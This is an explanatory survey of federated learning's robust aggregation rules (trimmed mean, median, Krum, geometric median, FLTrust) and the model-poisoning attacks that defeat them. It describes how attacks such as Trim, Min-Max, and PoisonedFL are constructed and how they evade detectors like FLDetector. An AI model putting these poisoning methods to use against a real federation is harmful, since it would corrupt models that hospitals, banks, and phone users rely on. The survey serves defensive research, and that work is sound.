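# Securing federated learning: strengthening standard robust aggregators or designing new Byzantine-robust rules

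## Federated learning and the standard robust aggregators

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server combines these changes into a new version of the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term and the basic algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the messages people type and the photos they take are good training data but are private and often too bulky to upload. According to *Back to the Drawing Board* by Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), Google has since used the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for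 speech recognition in Siri, and WeBank for predicting credit risk.

Keeping data on the clients protects privacy, but it also prevents the server from checking whether a client trained honestly, and a malicious client can send any update. Most defences therefore focus on how the server combines the updates. Researchers disagree about whether strengthening the established robust rules for this step is enough or whether the field needs new ones.

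### One training round

Training runs in rounds of three steps. The server first broadcasts the current global model, a vector $\theta^t$ of $d$ parameters, to all clients or to a random selection of them. Each client $i$ then improves the model on its own data, usually by several steps of stochastic gradient descent (small changes to the parameters, each in a direction that lowers the error on a batch of examples). It sends back the difference between its improved model and the one it received. This difference is the client update $g_i$. In the third step the server applies an aggregation rule, Agg, to the $n$ updates and moves the global model by the result:

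$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \eta \cdot \mathrm{Agg}(g_1, \dots, g_n),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

McMahan and colleagues used an average. Their algorithm, FedAvg, gives each client a weight in proportion to the number of its training examples. Work on security often drops the weights, as Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) do in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, and then FedAvg is simply

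$$\mathrm{Agg}(g_1, \dots, g_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i .$$

McMahan and colleagues knew that a deployed system would meet clients that send corrupted updates, and they left that problem aside. It is a serious one. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, showed in one line that a single malicious client controls the average completely. Suppose client $n$ wants the server to obtain some vector $U$. It sends

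$$g_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} g_i ,$$

the honest updates cancel, and the average equals $U$. The same trick defeats any weighted sum in which the attacker's weight is not zero. Adding honest clients does not help much, since the attacker only has to send a longer vector. The server could of course set the attacker's weight to zero, but first it would have to know who the attacker is.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, warned against relying on size to catch such vectors, because malicious updates of moderate size are hard to detect and can still do significant damage, even when few clients send them.

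### The threat model

In distributed computing, a Byzantine machine is one that may behave in any way. A Byzantine client may send any update, whether because of faulty hardware, a bad connection or an attacker. The server receives only a vector and cannot tell these causes apart, so a rule that withstands deliberate attacks also handles accidental faults.

The usual threat model assumes a powerful attacker. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the malicious clients know the aggregation rule and every honest update, and that they can act together. Fang and colleagues assume nearly the same, and explain that the server may publish its rule and the attacker may eavesdrop on the links between clients and server. The assumption is deliberately strong, because a guarantee that holds against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against one who knows less.

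The threat model assumes that fewer than half of the $n$ clients are malicious ($f < n/2$, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients). Without that limit, the malicious clients could send updates that agree with one another as well as the honest ones do, and a server with only the updates could not identify the honest group.

Attackers also differ in their goals and methods. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack forces chosen outputs on chosen inputs and leaves other outputs unchanged. In a backdoor attack, which is a type of targeted attack, the model misbehaves only when an input contains a certain feature, such as a small pattern of pixels that the attacker has planted in the training images. In data poisoning, the malicious client corrupts its training data and then trains as instructed, while in model poisoning it writes the update directly. Model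 poisoning is more powerful because the client can send updates that no dataset would produce. The standard aggregators mainly defend against untargeted attacks.

### Four robust aggregators

Four rules serve as the standard robust aggregators. Two of them, which Yin and colleagues analysed, treat each coordinate (each parameter of the model) separately. For the **coordinate-wise trimmed mean**, the server sorts the $n$ values of coordinate $k$ as $g_{(1)}[k] \le \dots \le g_{(n)}[k]$, discards the $c$ smallest and the $c$ largest, and averages the rest:

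$$\mathrm{TrMean}[k] = \frac{1}{n-2c}\sum_{i=c+1}^{n-c} g_{(i)}[k].$$

For the **coordinate-wise median** it takes the middle value:

$$\mathrm{Med}[k] = \mathrm{median}\{g_1[k], \dots, g_n[k]\}.$$

If at most $c$ clients are malicious, the trimmed mean of each coordinate lies within the range of the honest values. At least one of the $c+1$ largest values is honest, so no value that survives the trimming can exceed the largest honest value, and the same argument applies to the smallest values. The median also lies within the honest range as long as $f < n/2$. An attacker can still move either result within that range.

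**Krum**, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates. The natural idea is to choose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluding clients can defeat it. One sends a vector so remote that it drags the centre of the whole set away from the honest updates, and the other sends a vector at that new centre, which then wins. Krum avoids this by counting only near neighbours. For each client $i$, let $N_i$ be the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $g_i$. The server computes a score and returns the update with the lowest one:

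$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{Krum} = g_{i^*}, \quad i^* = \arg\min_i s(i).$$

The proof for Krum requires $2f+2 < n$, slightly more than an honest majority. It also requires the honest updates to be close to the true gradient. Their typical distance from it, multiplied by a factor that depends on $n$ and $f$, must be smaller than the gradient's length. With five clients and one attacker, the factor is about 4.2. When the share of attackers stays fixed, the factor grows in proportion to $n$, so the condition is harder to meet in a large federation.

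Krum also wastes information because it uses only one update. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with heterogeneous data (client datasets drawn from different distributions) spread over 1,000 clients. The plain average and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, while Krum reached 46.9%. Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring updates, reached 86.2%. Practitioners tend to prefer Multi-Krum for this reason, although its theory was slower to develop. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proved robustness for a modified version that tolerates any $f < n/2$. Only Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, claim a proof for Multi-Krum itself, and they also claim better bounds for Krum.

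The last of the four is the **geometric median**, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates:

$$\mathrm{GM} = \arg\min_{v} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert v - g_i \rVert .$$

The distances are not squared, and this makes all the difference. Minimising the sum of squared distances gives the ordinary average, where a client pulls harder the further away it stands. In the geometric median every client pulls with the same force, whatever its distance. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, use a classical bound that puts a number on this. If malicious clients hold a share $\theta < 1/2$ of the total weight, the exact geometric median lies no further from any reference point than

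$$\frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta}$$

times the distance of the furthest honest update from that point. The factor is about 2.7 when a fifth of the clients are malicious, 6 when two fifths are, and it grows without limit as the share approaches one half.

The geometric median has no closed formula, but the Weiszfeld algorithm approximates it. The server starts from a guess, averages the updates, weighting each in inverse proportion to its distance from the guess, and repeats with the result as the new guess. A few repetitions are enough in practice; the experiments in *FedSECA* (2024), a paper on another aggregation rule, use three. Because each repetition is a weighted average, the method also works with cryptographic protocols that let the server see sums but never individual updates. Pillutla and colleagues report that it needs three times as much communication as FedAvg. Their guarantee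 allows for arbitrary updates but requires every client to follow the cryptographic protocol, so it does not cover the full Byzantine model.

How good can such rules be? For the case where all clients draw their data from one distribution, Yin and colleagues gave a fairly complete answer. Let each client hold $N$ examples and let $\alpha = f/n$ be the malicious share. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum) no algorithm can bring the error below the order of

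$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\left(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

The factor $1/\sqrt{N}$ is the noise in one client's data, $1/\sqrt{n}$ reflects the benefit of averaging over many clients, and $\alpha$ is the bias that the attackers can always cause. Training with the trimmed mean attains this order, as does training with the median when $N$ is at least about as large as $n$. A new rule could still improve the constants or how the error depends on the number of parameters, but there is little other room for improvement under these assumptions. The case for new rules has to rest on settings where the assumptions fail, above all on heterogeneous data.

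### A five-client example

In a small example, five clients train a model with two parameters. Four are honest and send the updates (1, 1), (1.2, 1.2), (0.8, 0.8) and (1.1, 0.9). The fifth is malicious and sends (3, 3). The server is given $f = 1$ and trims $c = 1$ value at each end. Ideally it would recover the mean of the honest updates, (1.025, 0.975).

FedAvg gives (1.42, 1.38), well outside the honest range. For the median, the server sorts the first coordinates as 0.8, 1, 1.1, 1.2, 3 and the second as 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.2, 3, and takes the middle values, (1.1, 1.0). The trimmed mean drops 0.8 and 3 from both lists and averages the rest to get about (1.1, 1.03). This is a little high because trimming removes an honest low value along with the malicious high one.

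Krum scores each update using its $5 - 1 - 2 = 2$ nearest neighbours. The closest update to (1, 1) is (1.1, 0.9), at squared distance 0.02, and two others tie for second at 0.08, so (1, 1) scores 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10. The update (1.1, 0.9) scores 0.12, the other two honest updates score 0.18 each, and the malicious one scores 14.48. Krum returns (1, 1) because it has the lowest score.

| Rule | Output | Distance from the honest mean |
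|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | (1.42, 1.38) | 0.57 |
| Trimmed mean | (1.10, 1.03) | 0.10 |
| Median | (1.10, 1.00) | 0.08 |
| Krum | (1.00, 1.00) | 0.04 |
| Geometric median | about (1.05, 1.00) | 0.03 |

If the malicious client sends (300, 300) instead, FedAvg jumps to (60.82, 60.78). The trimmed mean, the median and Krum return exactly the same results as before, and the geometric median barely moves. But (3, 3) and (300, 300) are both crude attacks. An attacker who knows the rule would do better to stay close to the honest updates, and has more room when those updates differ more from one another.

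### The positions

Much of the field still responds to such attacks by designing new aggregation rules. *EnCAgg* (2026), for example, proposes one that clusters the updates to defend against model poisoning that changes over time.

Other methods keep the standard aggregators but change their inputs, a step known as pre-aggregation. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, average the updates in small random groups before applying a standard aggregator. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, the server aggregates momentums, which are running averages of each client's gradients over past rounds. Fang and colleagues, who call their method FoundationFL, argue that new rules are unnecessary if the server adds synthetic updates to those from the clients.

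A smaller group of papers proposes changing what clients send. Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *FRL*, argue that poisoning succeeds because clients can send any vector of real numbers. In their system, the network's weights are random and fixed, and training selects which connections to keep. Each client ranks the connections by how useful they are on its own data, the server adds up the rankings, and the top-ranked connections (half of them in the experiments) form the model. The most a malicious client can do is submit a bad ranking. With 10% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 56.3% under the trimmed mean and from 85.3% to 79.0% under ranking.

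Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) challenged that advantage in *Not All Edges are Equally Robust*. They noticed that some connections are so close to the cut-off between kept and dropped that a few votes can flip them. An attack concentrated on these connections did 3.7 times as much damage as earlier attacks on the system. Restricting what clients may send makes the attacker's task harder, but evidently the server still needs a defence.

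The remaining position is that simple rules are enough because realistic attacks are weak. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that earlier work on untargeted attacks commonly assumes that the attacker controls 20% to 50% of the clients. Gboard has about a billion installations, so controlling a quarter of its clients would mean controlling 250 million phones. The paper puts the practical ceiling at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device. At those levels, even the plain average lost fairly little accuracy on CIFAR-10, falling from 86.6% to 85.1% under data poisoning and to 82.9% under model poisoning. With a robust rule, even attackers who controlled 1% of the clients reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings.

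This argument is strong for keyboards and voice assistants, but weaker as a case for leaving out defences altogether. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, model poisoning by one client in ten thousand lowered the accuracy of plain averaging by ten points. In a federation of a hundred banks or hospitals, a single bad member is already 1% of the clients. For such federations, Shejwalkar and colleagues rely on contracts and professionally maintained software to keep model poisoning unlikely. That is reasonable, but it is not a claim about aggregation.

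*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that when malicious clients only mislabel their training data, and the data are heterogeneous enough, the error of the plain average is of the best possible order. Robust aggregators do not always beat it in this setting. The restriction to mislabelling is essential because a client that can write its own update can still move the average wherever it wants.

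## Why the standard aggregators fail

All four standard aggregators assume that honest updates lie close together, so an update far from the others is suspect. This assumption fails when clients hold different data, because honest updates then lie far apart even without an attacker. It also fails when an attacker keeps the malicious updates among the honest ones. Even where a rule limits the damage in each round, a small error that is always in the same direction can ruin the model over thousands of rounds.

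### Failure without an attacker

Karimireddy and colleagues illustrate the effect of heterogeneity with clients that each send a single number. Suppose there are $2k+1$ clients, all honest, of whom $k+1$ send −1 and $k$ send +1. The average is $-1/(2k+1)$, which is close to zero in a large federation. The median is −1, and so is the geometric median, since the two are the same in one dimension. Krum also returns −1. It must return one client's update, so it cannot return zero, and it picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbours. With $f = 0$, it counts $2k-1$ neighbours. The sum is $4(k-1)$ for a client at −1, which has $k$ others at the same value, and $4k$ for a client at +1, which has only $k-1$.

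All three rules disregard the updates from almost half of the clients, even though no client has misbehaved. If a single client switched from −1 to +1, the output of all three would jump to the other extreme.

The trimmed mean handles this example well because it removes the same number of values of each kind. With 101 clients and $c = 20$, it returns −1/61. It fails when the groups are unequal. If 15 of 100 honest clients send 1 and the other 85 send 0, the trimmed mean with $c = 20$ removes all fifteen ones and returns 0 instead of 0.15. It discards every value from a group of at most $c$ clients at one end of the range.

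The same thing happens in real training. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 20 honest clients and no attacker. They made the data imbalanced, so that each successive digit had only a fraction as many examples as the one before. When all clients drew from the same distribution, the median reached 97.72% accuracy, about a point below the plain average. With non-IID data, the median fell to 80.36%, while the average stayed at 98.75%. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, a model with about 80% accuracy has learned only the two or three most common digits.

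Larger training batches do not help when the clients' data is non-IID. They reduce the noise in each client's update, which draws the updates together if the data is IID. With non-IID data, the updates still differ because the datasets differ.

An attacker can create the same kind of imbalance where the data are balanced. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues designed for this purpose, all malicious clients pick one honest client and copy its update in every round. If 11 honest clients send +1 and 9 send −1, adding five malicious clients that copy one of the nine flips the median from +1 to −1, while the average moves only from 0.10 to −0.12. The server cannot filter out the copies by their content, since each matches an honest update. It could discard exact duplicates, but the attacker could avoid this by adding a little noise to each copy.

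The table gives test accuracy in per cent. In the mimic attack, five of the 25 clients were malicious. The experiments with and without an attacker had different set-ups, so the useful comparison is between IID and non-IID data within each pair of columns.

| Rule | No attacker, IID | No attacker, non-IID | Mimic, IID | Mimic, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79 | 98.75 | 93.20 | 92.73 |
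| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 | 90.36 | 37.33 |
| Median | 97.72 | 80.36 | 90.80 | 64.27 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 | 92.92 | 78.93 |

The plain average did better than all three robust rules because five copies of one honest client's update can at most give that client six times its usual weight. This ranking holds only for the mimic attack. Centred clipping, a newer robust rule that shortens updates lying too far from a reference point, kept 91.53% accuracy under the same attack, so heterogeneity does not defeat every robust rule.

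How much of this damage could a better rule avoid? Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, give a fairly precise answer. They describe heterogeneity by a number $G^2$, which bounds the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean. Training aims to bring the mean gradient to zero. With $f$ malicious clients among $n$, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient smaller than the order of

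$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2,$$

because the server may confuse a malicious client with an honest one that holds unusual data. More rounds of training do not lower this floor.

Allouah and colleagues call an aggregator $(f, \kappa)$-robust if its squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. With $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, the best possible $\kappa$ is $f/(n-2f)$, which goes to zero as the attackers disappear. The trimmed mean comes close to this when attackers are few. For Krum, the median and the geometric median, the bound on $\kappa$ stays well above the best possible value and does not go to zero even when $f$ does. For example, if an odd number of honest clients split almost evenly between +1 and −1, the variance of their updates is about 1, and the median misses their mean by about 1. On heterogeneous data, a server that uses one of these three rules can therefore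 be less accurate than one that takes a plain average, even when nobody attacks.

### Attacks inside the honest spread

Heterogeneity also gives an attacker somewhere to hide. Earlier work on model poisoning had defeated only the plain average. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, looked for the most damaging updates against a given robust rule. (Minghong Fang, the first author, later led the work on FoundationFL.)

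Let $s$ be a vector with an entry for each parameter, +1 if the parameter would increase in this round without an attack and −1 if it would decrease. The attacker controls clients 1 to $f$ and replaces their updates with $g'_1, \dots, g'_f$ so as to maximise

$$s^\top\big(\mathrm{Agg}(g_1, \dots, g_n) - \mathrm{Agg}(g'_1, \dots, g'_f, g_{f+1}, \dots, g_n)\big).$$

In words, the attacker pushes the parameters as far as possible against the direction of honest training.

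For the trimmed mean, this problem has an exact solution, known as the **Trim attack**. Where honest training would raise a parameter, the malicious clients all send values below the smallest honest one. Where it would lower the parameter, they send values above the largest. The distance above or below doesn't matter, because with $c = f$ the server trims every malicious value. But it also trims the $f$ honest values at the other end, which would have moved the parameter furthest in the right direction. It then averages the remaining $n - 2f$ honest values, which are biased in the wrong direction. The attacker can therefore stay just outside the honest range, where the values attract little attention. Fang, Cao and colleagues use the same attack against the median.

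The damage depends on how widely the honest values spread. Suppose 80 honest clients send values for one parameter that follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu > 0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and 20 malicious clients carry out the Trim attack. The trimmed mean averages the lowest 60 honest values and lands about $0.42\sigma$ below $\mu$, while the median lands about $0.32\sigma$ below. The attack only slows training if $\mu$ is larger than this shift, but it moves the parameter the wrong way if $\mu$ is smaller. Heterogeneous data increase $\sigma$, so they let an attacker reverse more parameters.

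Krum returns a single update, so the attacker tries to have a malicious one selected. In the **Krum attack** that update is $-\lambda s$, a step of size $\lambda$ against the honest direction in every parameter, and the attacker solves

$$\max \lambda \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Krum}(g'_1, \dots, g'_f, g_{f+1}, \dots, g_n) = g'_1 = -\lambda s.$$

The other malicious clients send near-copies of $g'_1$ to give it close neighbours. With 100 clients and 20 attackers, Krum compares each update with its 78 nearest neighbours. Nineteen of these can come from the other attackers, so $g'_1$ has to be reasonably near only 59 of the 80 honest updates. Fang, Cao and colleagues prove an upper limit on $\lambda$ that rises with the distances among the honest updates. Once Krum selects the malicious update, that update alone determines the global model's step.

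The error rates in the next table reflect that difference. They are given in per cent, without an attack and under the attack designed for each rule. There were 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and the data was moderately heterogeneous. The attacker knew all honest updates, and the server was given the number of attackers, which a real server would not have.

| Data and model | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
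|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 14 → 80 | 12 → 52 | 13 → 29 |
| MNIST, neural network | 11 → 77 | 6 → 23 | 6 → 32 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), neural network | 16 → 91 | 10 → 28 | 9 → 29 |
| CH-MNIST (tissue images), neural network | 29 → 81 | 17 → 69 | 17 → 63 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis, neural network | 3 → 17 | 2 → 15 | 3 → 18 |

Random vectors drawn to resemble the honest updates did little harm in most of these tests, so the damage comes from the direction the attacker chooses. Attackers who saw only their own clients' data and updates still raised the neural network's error on MNIST under Krum to 75%, almost as high as with full knowledge. They did less well against the trimmed mean, raising the error to 14%, compared with 23% with full knowledge.

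The logistic regression row is the most relevant to the theory, because the rules have guarantees for that model. Fang, Cao and colleagues reasonably argue that the guarantees still hold but are little guide to practice, because they give only the order of the error, without the constants. However, the experiments use non-IID data, while the optimal rates of Yin and colleagues assume that all clients draw from one distribution. The guarantee may therefore not cover some of the damage.

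The Trim and Krum attacks each target a particular rule. In 2021 Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed two attacks, **Min-Max** and **Min-Sum**, whose constraints refer only to the honest updates. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, tested both, and the supplement to the 2025 version describes how they work. The attacker starts from the average of the honest updates and moves away from it in a fixed direction $p$, so that the malicious update is $g' = \bar g + \gamma p$ with $\gamma$ as large as the constraint permits. For Min-Max, the malicious update may lie no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates lie from each other:

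$$\max_i \lVert g' - g_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert .$$

Min-Sum instead keeps the sum of the distances from $g'$ to all honest updates at or below the largest such sum for an honest update.

These limits leave an attacker a lot of room in a model with many parameters. Suppose each honest update lies at distance $R$ from the honest mean, in a direction unrelated to the others. Any two honest updates are about $\sqrt{2}R$ apart. A malicious update at distance $\gamma$ from the mean, also in an unrelated direction, lies about $\sqrt{R^2 + \gamma^2}$ from each honest one, so Min-Max permits $\gamma$ up to $R$. At that distance, the malicious update is no more unusual than a typical honest one, but the malicious clients all deviate in the same direction, while honest deviations point in different directions and largely cancel.

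If the attacker's room to deviate comes from differences among honest updates, these attacks should weaken as the clients' data become more alike. Xie and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10, where earlier attacks did less damage when the data were close to IID.

### Small biases over many rounds

In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg went further in hiding the attack. Their malicious clients shift each parameter away from the honest mean by a fraction of a standard deviation. Xie and colleagues used a shift of 0.74 standard deviations in their tests. If the honest values are normally distributed, about 46% of honest clients deviate from the mean by more than that.

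Comparing whole updates does not expose the attacker and may even favour the malicious update. With $d$ independent parameters, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared distance between two honest updates is about $2d\sigma^2$, while the squared distance between a malicious update and an honest one is only about $1.55d\sigma^2$. The malicious update is closer to the centre than the honest ones are, so Krum would give it a better score.

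A standard aggregator also computes its result from the current round's updates alone. Suppose a malicious client adds a bias $\varepsilon$ to a parameter for which honest updates vary by a much larger amount $\sigma$. In any single round, the client sends a value that an honest client could easily have sent. Over $T$ rounds, independent honest deviations partly cancel and add up to about $\sigma\sqrt{T}$, while the bias adds up to $\varepsilon T$. If $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, the accumulated bias equals the noise after 100 rounds and is three times as large after 900. A server could detect this from a record of past updates, but not from the current round alone, however it combines the updates.

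Published results differ on how much damage *A Little Is Enough* does. Karimireddy and colleagues count it among the attacks whose small, steady bias broke most earlier robust methods. Xie and colleagues found almost no effect. On CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean's error rose from 34.7% to 35.2%, and the median's did not rise. They attribute this to existing attacks computing the malicious updates separately in each round, so that the effects partly cancel.

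Xie and colleagues showed this cancellation for the Trim attack on MNIST, with the trimmed mean as the defence. During roughly the first 1,000 rounds, about 10% of the signs in the malicious updates changed from one round to the next, and the model's error was high. In the last 1,500 or so rounds, more than 40% of the signs changed, and the model recovered. This fits the attack's objective, which is to oppose whatever direction honest training takes, because that direction keeps changing near a good model. They did not measure sign changes for *A Little Is Enough*, so the reason for its weak results is less certain.

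Their own attack, **PoisonedFL**, avoids the cancellation by fixing a direction once. At the start the attacker draws a random vector of signs $r$, with an entry of +1 or −1 for each parameter, and all malicious updates keep these signs throughout training. If $A^t$ is the aggregated update in round $t$, the objective is

$$\max \Big\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{T} A^t \Big\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^t\Big) = r .$$

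The direction can be random because moving a model far enough in almost any random direction reduces its accuracy to that of random guessing. Only the sizes of the malicious entries vary from round to round. Every client receives the global model, so the attacker can base these sizes on its recent changes. The attacker reduces them when the model stops moving in the direction $r$, since this suggests that a defence is removing the malicious updates. The attack requires no honest updates, no training data and no knowledge of the aggregation rule.

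Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL with 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, and the server selected a random tenth of all clients in each round. The table shows the error rates on CIFAR-10 in per cent; random guessing among the ten classes gives 90%. The column for the attacks of Fang, Cao and colleagues shows the Krum attack against Multi-Krum and the Trim attack against the other rules.

| Rule | No attack | Trim or Krum | Min-Max | Min-Sum | A Little Is Enough | PoisonedFL |
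|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 34.2 | 72.1 | 95.0 | 50.9 | 34.9 | 90.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 35.2 | 90.0 |
| Median | 34.5 | 52.0 | 54.6 | 46.0 | 34.3 | 90.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 34.8 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 40.6 | 34.6 | 90.0 |

The standard rules limited the earlier attacks but did not stop PoisonedFL. Across five datasets, it raised the error by 16 to 91 percentage points against plain averaging and eight defences. In 29 of the 45 combinations of dataset and rule, the resulting model was about as good as random guessing or worse. PoisonedFL was not always the strongest attack. On a dataset of customer purchases, the Trim attack raised the trimmed mean's error to 70%, while PoisonedFL raised it to only 54%.

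The median and the trimmed mean fail for much the same reason as under the Trim attack. Even when the server does not use the malicious values directly, they change which honest values end up in the middle, and PoisonedFL always shifts the result in the same direction. The size of the malicious updates hardly matters for these two rules, since a variant of the attack with enormous updates did about as much damage as the version that limits their size. Multi-Krum discards whole updates, so the attacker does have to limit the size of malicious updates to get past it. According to the supplement, about 32% of PoisonedFL's malicious updates got past Multi-Krum on the purchase data, which was enough for the attack to succeed.

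In their work on PoisonedFL, Xie and colleagues also point out that an attacker can simulate phones on a laptop instead of breaking into real ones. This weakens the argument that large federations are safe because an attacker would have to compromise millions of phones. Each fake client takes far less effort, but the attacker would still need many of them. On CIFAR-10, 5% fake clients were enough to break six of the eight defences, and 5% of a billion installations is 50 million. Xie and colleagues accept that the attack is harder to carry out against federations of banks or hospitals, which usually verify their members.

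An attacker may want to degrade the model without destroying it. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) introduces FedSA, an attack that lets the attacker set the amount of damage in advance. A server that watches only for a sudden collapse in accuracy could easily miss it.

### What the remedies need

When heterogeneity causes the failure, the remedy is to reduce the variance among the honest updates. If an aggregator's squared error is at most $\kappa$ times that variance, halving the variance halves the bound without any change to the rule. Lower variance also leaves less room for the Trim and Min-Max attacks. For these reasons, both Karimireddy and colleagues and Allouah and colleagues mix the updates before aggregating them. Mixing cannot remove the error floor of $(f/n)G^2$, which comes from the clients' data.

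Lower variance limits what a hidden attacker can do but does not identify the attacker. For that, the server needs to compare the updates with a trusted reference that did not come from the clients. Fang, Cao and colleagues had the server drop updates that led to a large loss on a validation dataset it held. This worked against attacks based on the trimmed mean but not against those based on Krum. FLTrust, a newer rule, compares each client's update with one the server computes from a small clean dataset. It held up well against several earlier attacks, but PoisonedFL raised its error on MNIST from 3.4% to 88.7%. A trusted reference is evidently of limited use if slightly harmful updates can pass the comparison every time.

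To defend against a bias that builds up slowly, the server needs to use information from past rounds, for instance through momentum. This works best when honest clients' deviations average out over time, as they do with IID data. With heterogeneous data, an honest client with unusual examples also deviates in the same direction round after round, so its accumulated deviation grows like the attacker's.

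The detection method FLDetector compares each client's updates across rounds and treats inconsistency as a sign of malice. The PoisonedFL attack sends consistent updates by design, and FLDetector classified all the malicious clients as benign. Xie and colleagues then tried the opposite test, flagging clients whose updates changed sign too rarely. This caught the original attack, but it failed once the attacker flipped somewhat more than 8% of the signs at random, and the modified attack still ruined the model.

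## New aggregation rules and the information they use

For each parameter, the median uses only one number per client, taken from the current round. Newer rules use more information. The server may compare each client update with one it trusts, keep a record of past rounds, or examine how the values in an update relate to each other across parameters. The extra information often helps, but some of it is hard to obtain, and attackers have found ways to evade checks based on much of it.

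### What coordinate-wise rules leave out

The median and the trimmed mean aggregate each parameter separately, so they can miss an update that would suit all clients. Suppose three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which partly agrees with every client's update. The median and the trimmed mean with $c = 1$ are both (0, 0, 0), so the model does not change. Something similar can happen with heterogeneous data, when each client's examples affect a different set of parameters.

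Coordinate-wise rules also ignore correlations between parameters. If two parameters always rise and fall together in honest updates, with values such as (1, 1) and (−1, −1), then an update of (1, −1) is suspicious. These rules miss it because they handle each parameter separately, and each value is ordinary for its own parameter.

The total error also grows with the number of parameters. In the earlier example of the Trim attack, with 20 malicious clients among 100, the trimmed mean is about $0.42\sigma$ from the honest mean in one parameter. If the attacker does this in all $d$ parameters, the total error is $0.42\sigma\sqrt{d}$, or $420\sigma$ for a model with a million parameters. If honest deviations are independent, a plain average of the 80 honest updates is off by about $112\sigma$ through chance.

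Krum compares whole updates, which gives it the opposite weakness. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault pointed out in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) that an attacker can put the whole deviation into one parameter. Honest updates with independent noise lie about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart. Now take the honest mean and change a single parameter by $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The result is just as far from each honest update as they are from one another, so its distances look normal. Yet in a model with a million parameters, that one parameter is off by 1,000 standard deviations. Their own rule, Bulyan, first selects updates as Krum does and then trims each coordinate, but it needs $n \ge 4f+3$ and so tolerates fewer than a quarter of clients being malicious. (GAS, a method in the next section, splits updates into shorter pieces for the same reason.)

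### A trusted reference

In FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues introduced in 2021, the server trains too. It holds a small clean dataset of about 100 examples, known as the root dataset, and in every round it computes an update $g_0$ from these examples just as a client would. (The second author is Minghong Fang, of FoundationFL.) Each client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's, with negative values set to zero:

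$$TS_i = \max\left(0, \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right).$$

The server then rescales every client update to the length of $g_0$ and takes an average weighted by trust:

$$\mathrm{FLTrust} = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n} TS_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i .$$

*FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) explains the two safeguards. Without the cut at zero, an update that opposes the server's would enter the average with a negative weight. The rescaling stops a client from gaining influence by sending a long vector.

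In the five-client example from the first section, suppose the server's own update is (1, 1). The malicious update (3, 3) points the same way, so it gets full trust, but the server shortens it to (1, 1). The result is about (1.02, 0.98), almost exactly the honest mean. If the malicious client sends (−3, −3) instead, its trust score is zero. Since the reference update comes from the server, the rule doesn't depend on an honest majority.

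Attackers can still influence the model when updates are weighted by trust scores. A malicious update at 45 degrees to $g_0$ has a score of 0.71. If 20 malicious clients send this update and 80 honest ones agree perfectly with the server, the attackers push the model perpendicular to $g_0$ by about 11% of the server update's length. This matters little in one round, but attackers can push in the same direction every round, as they do in PoisonedFL.

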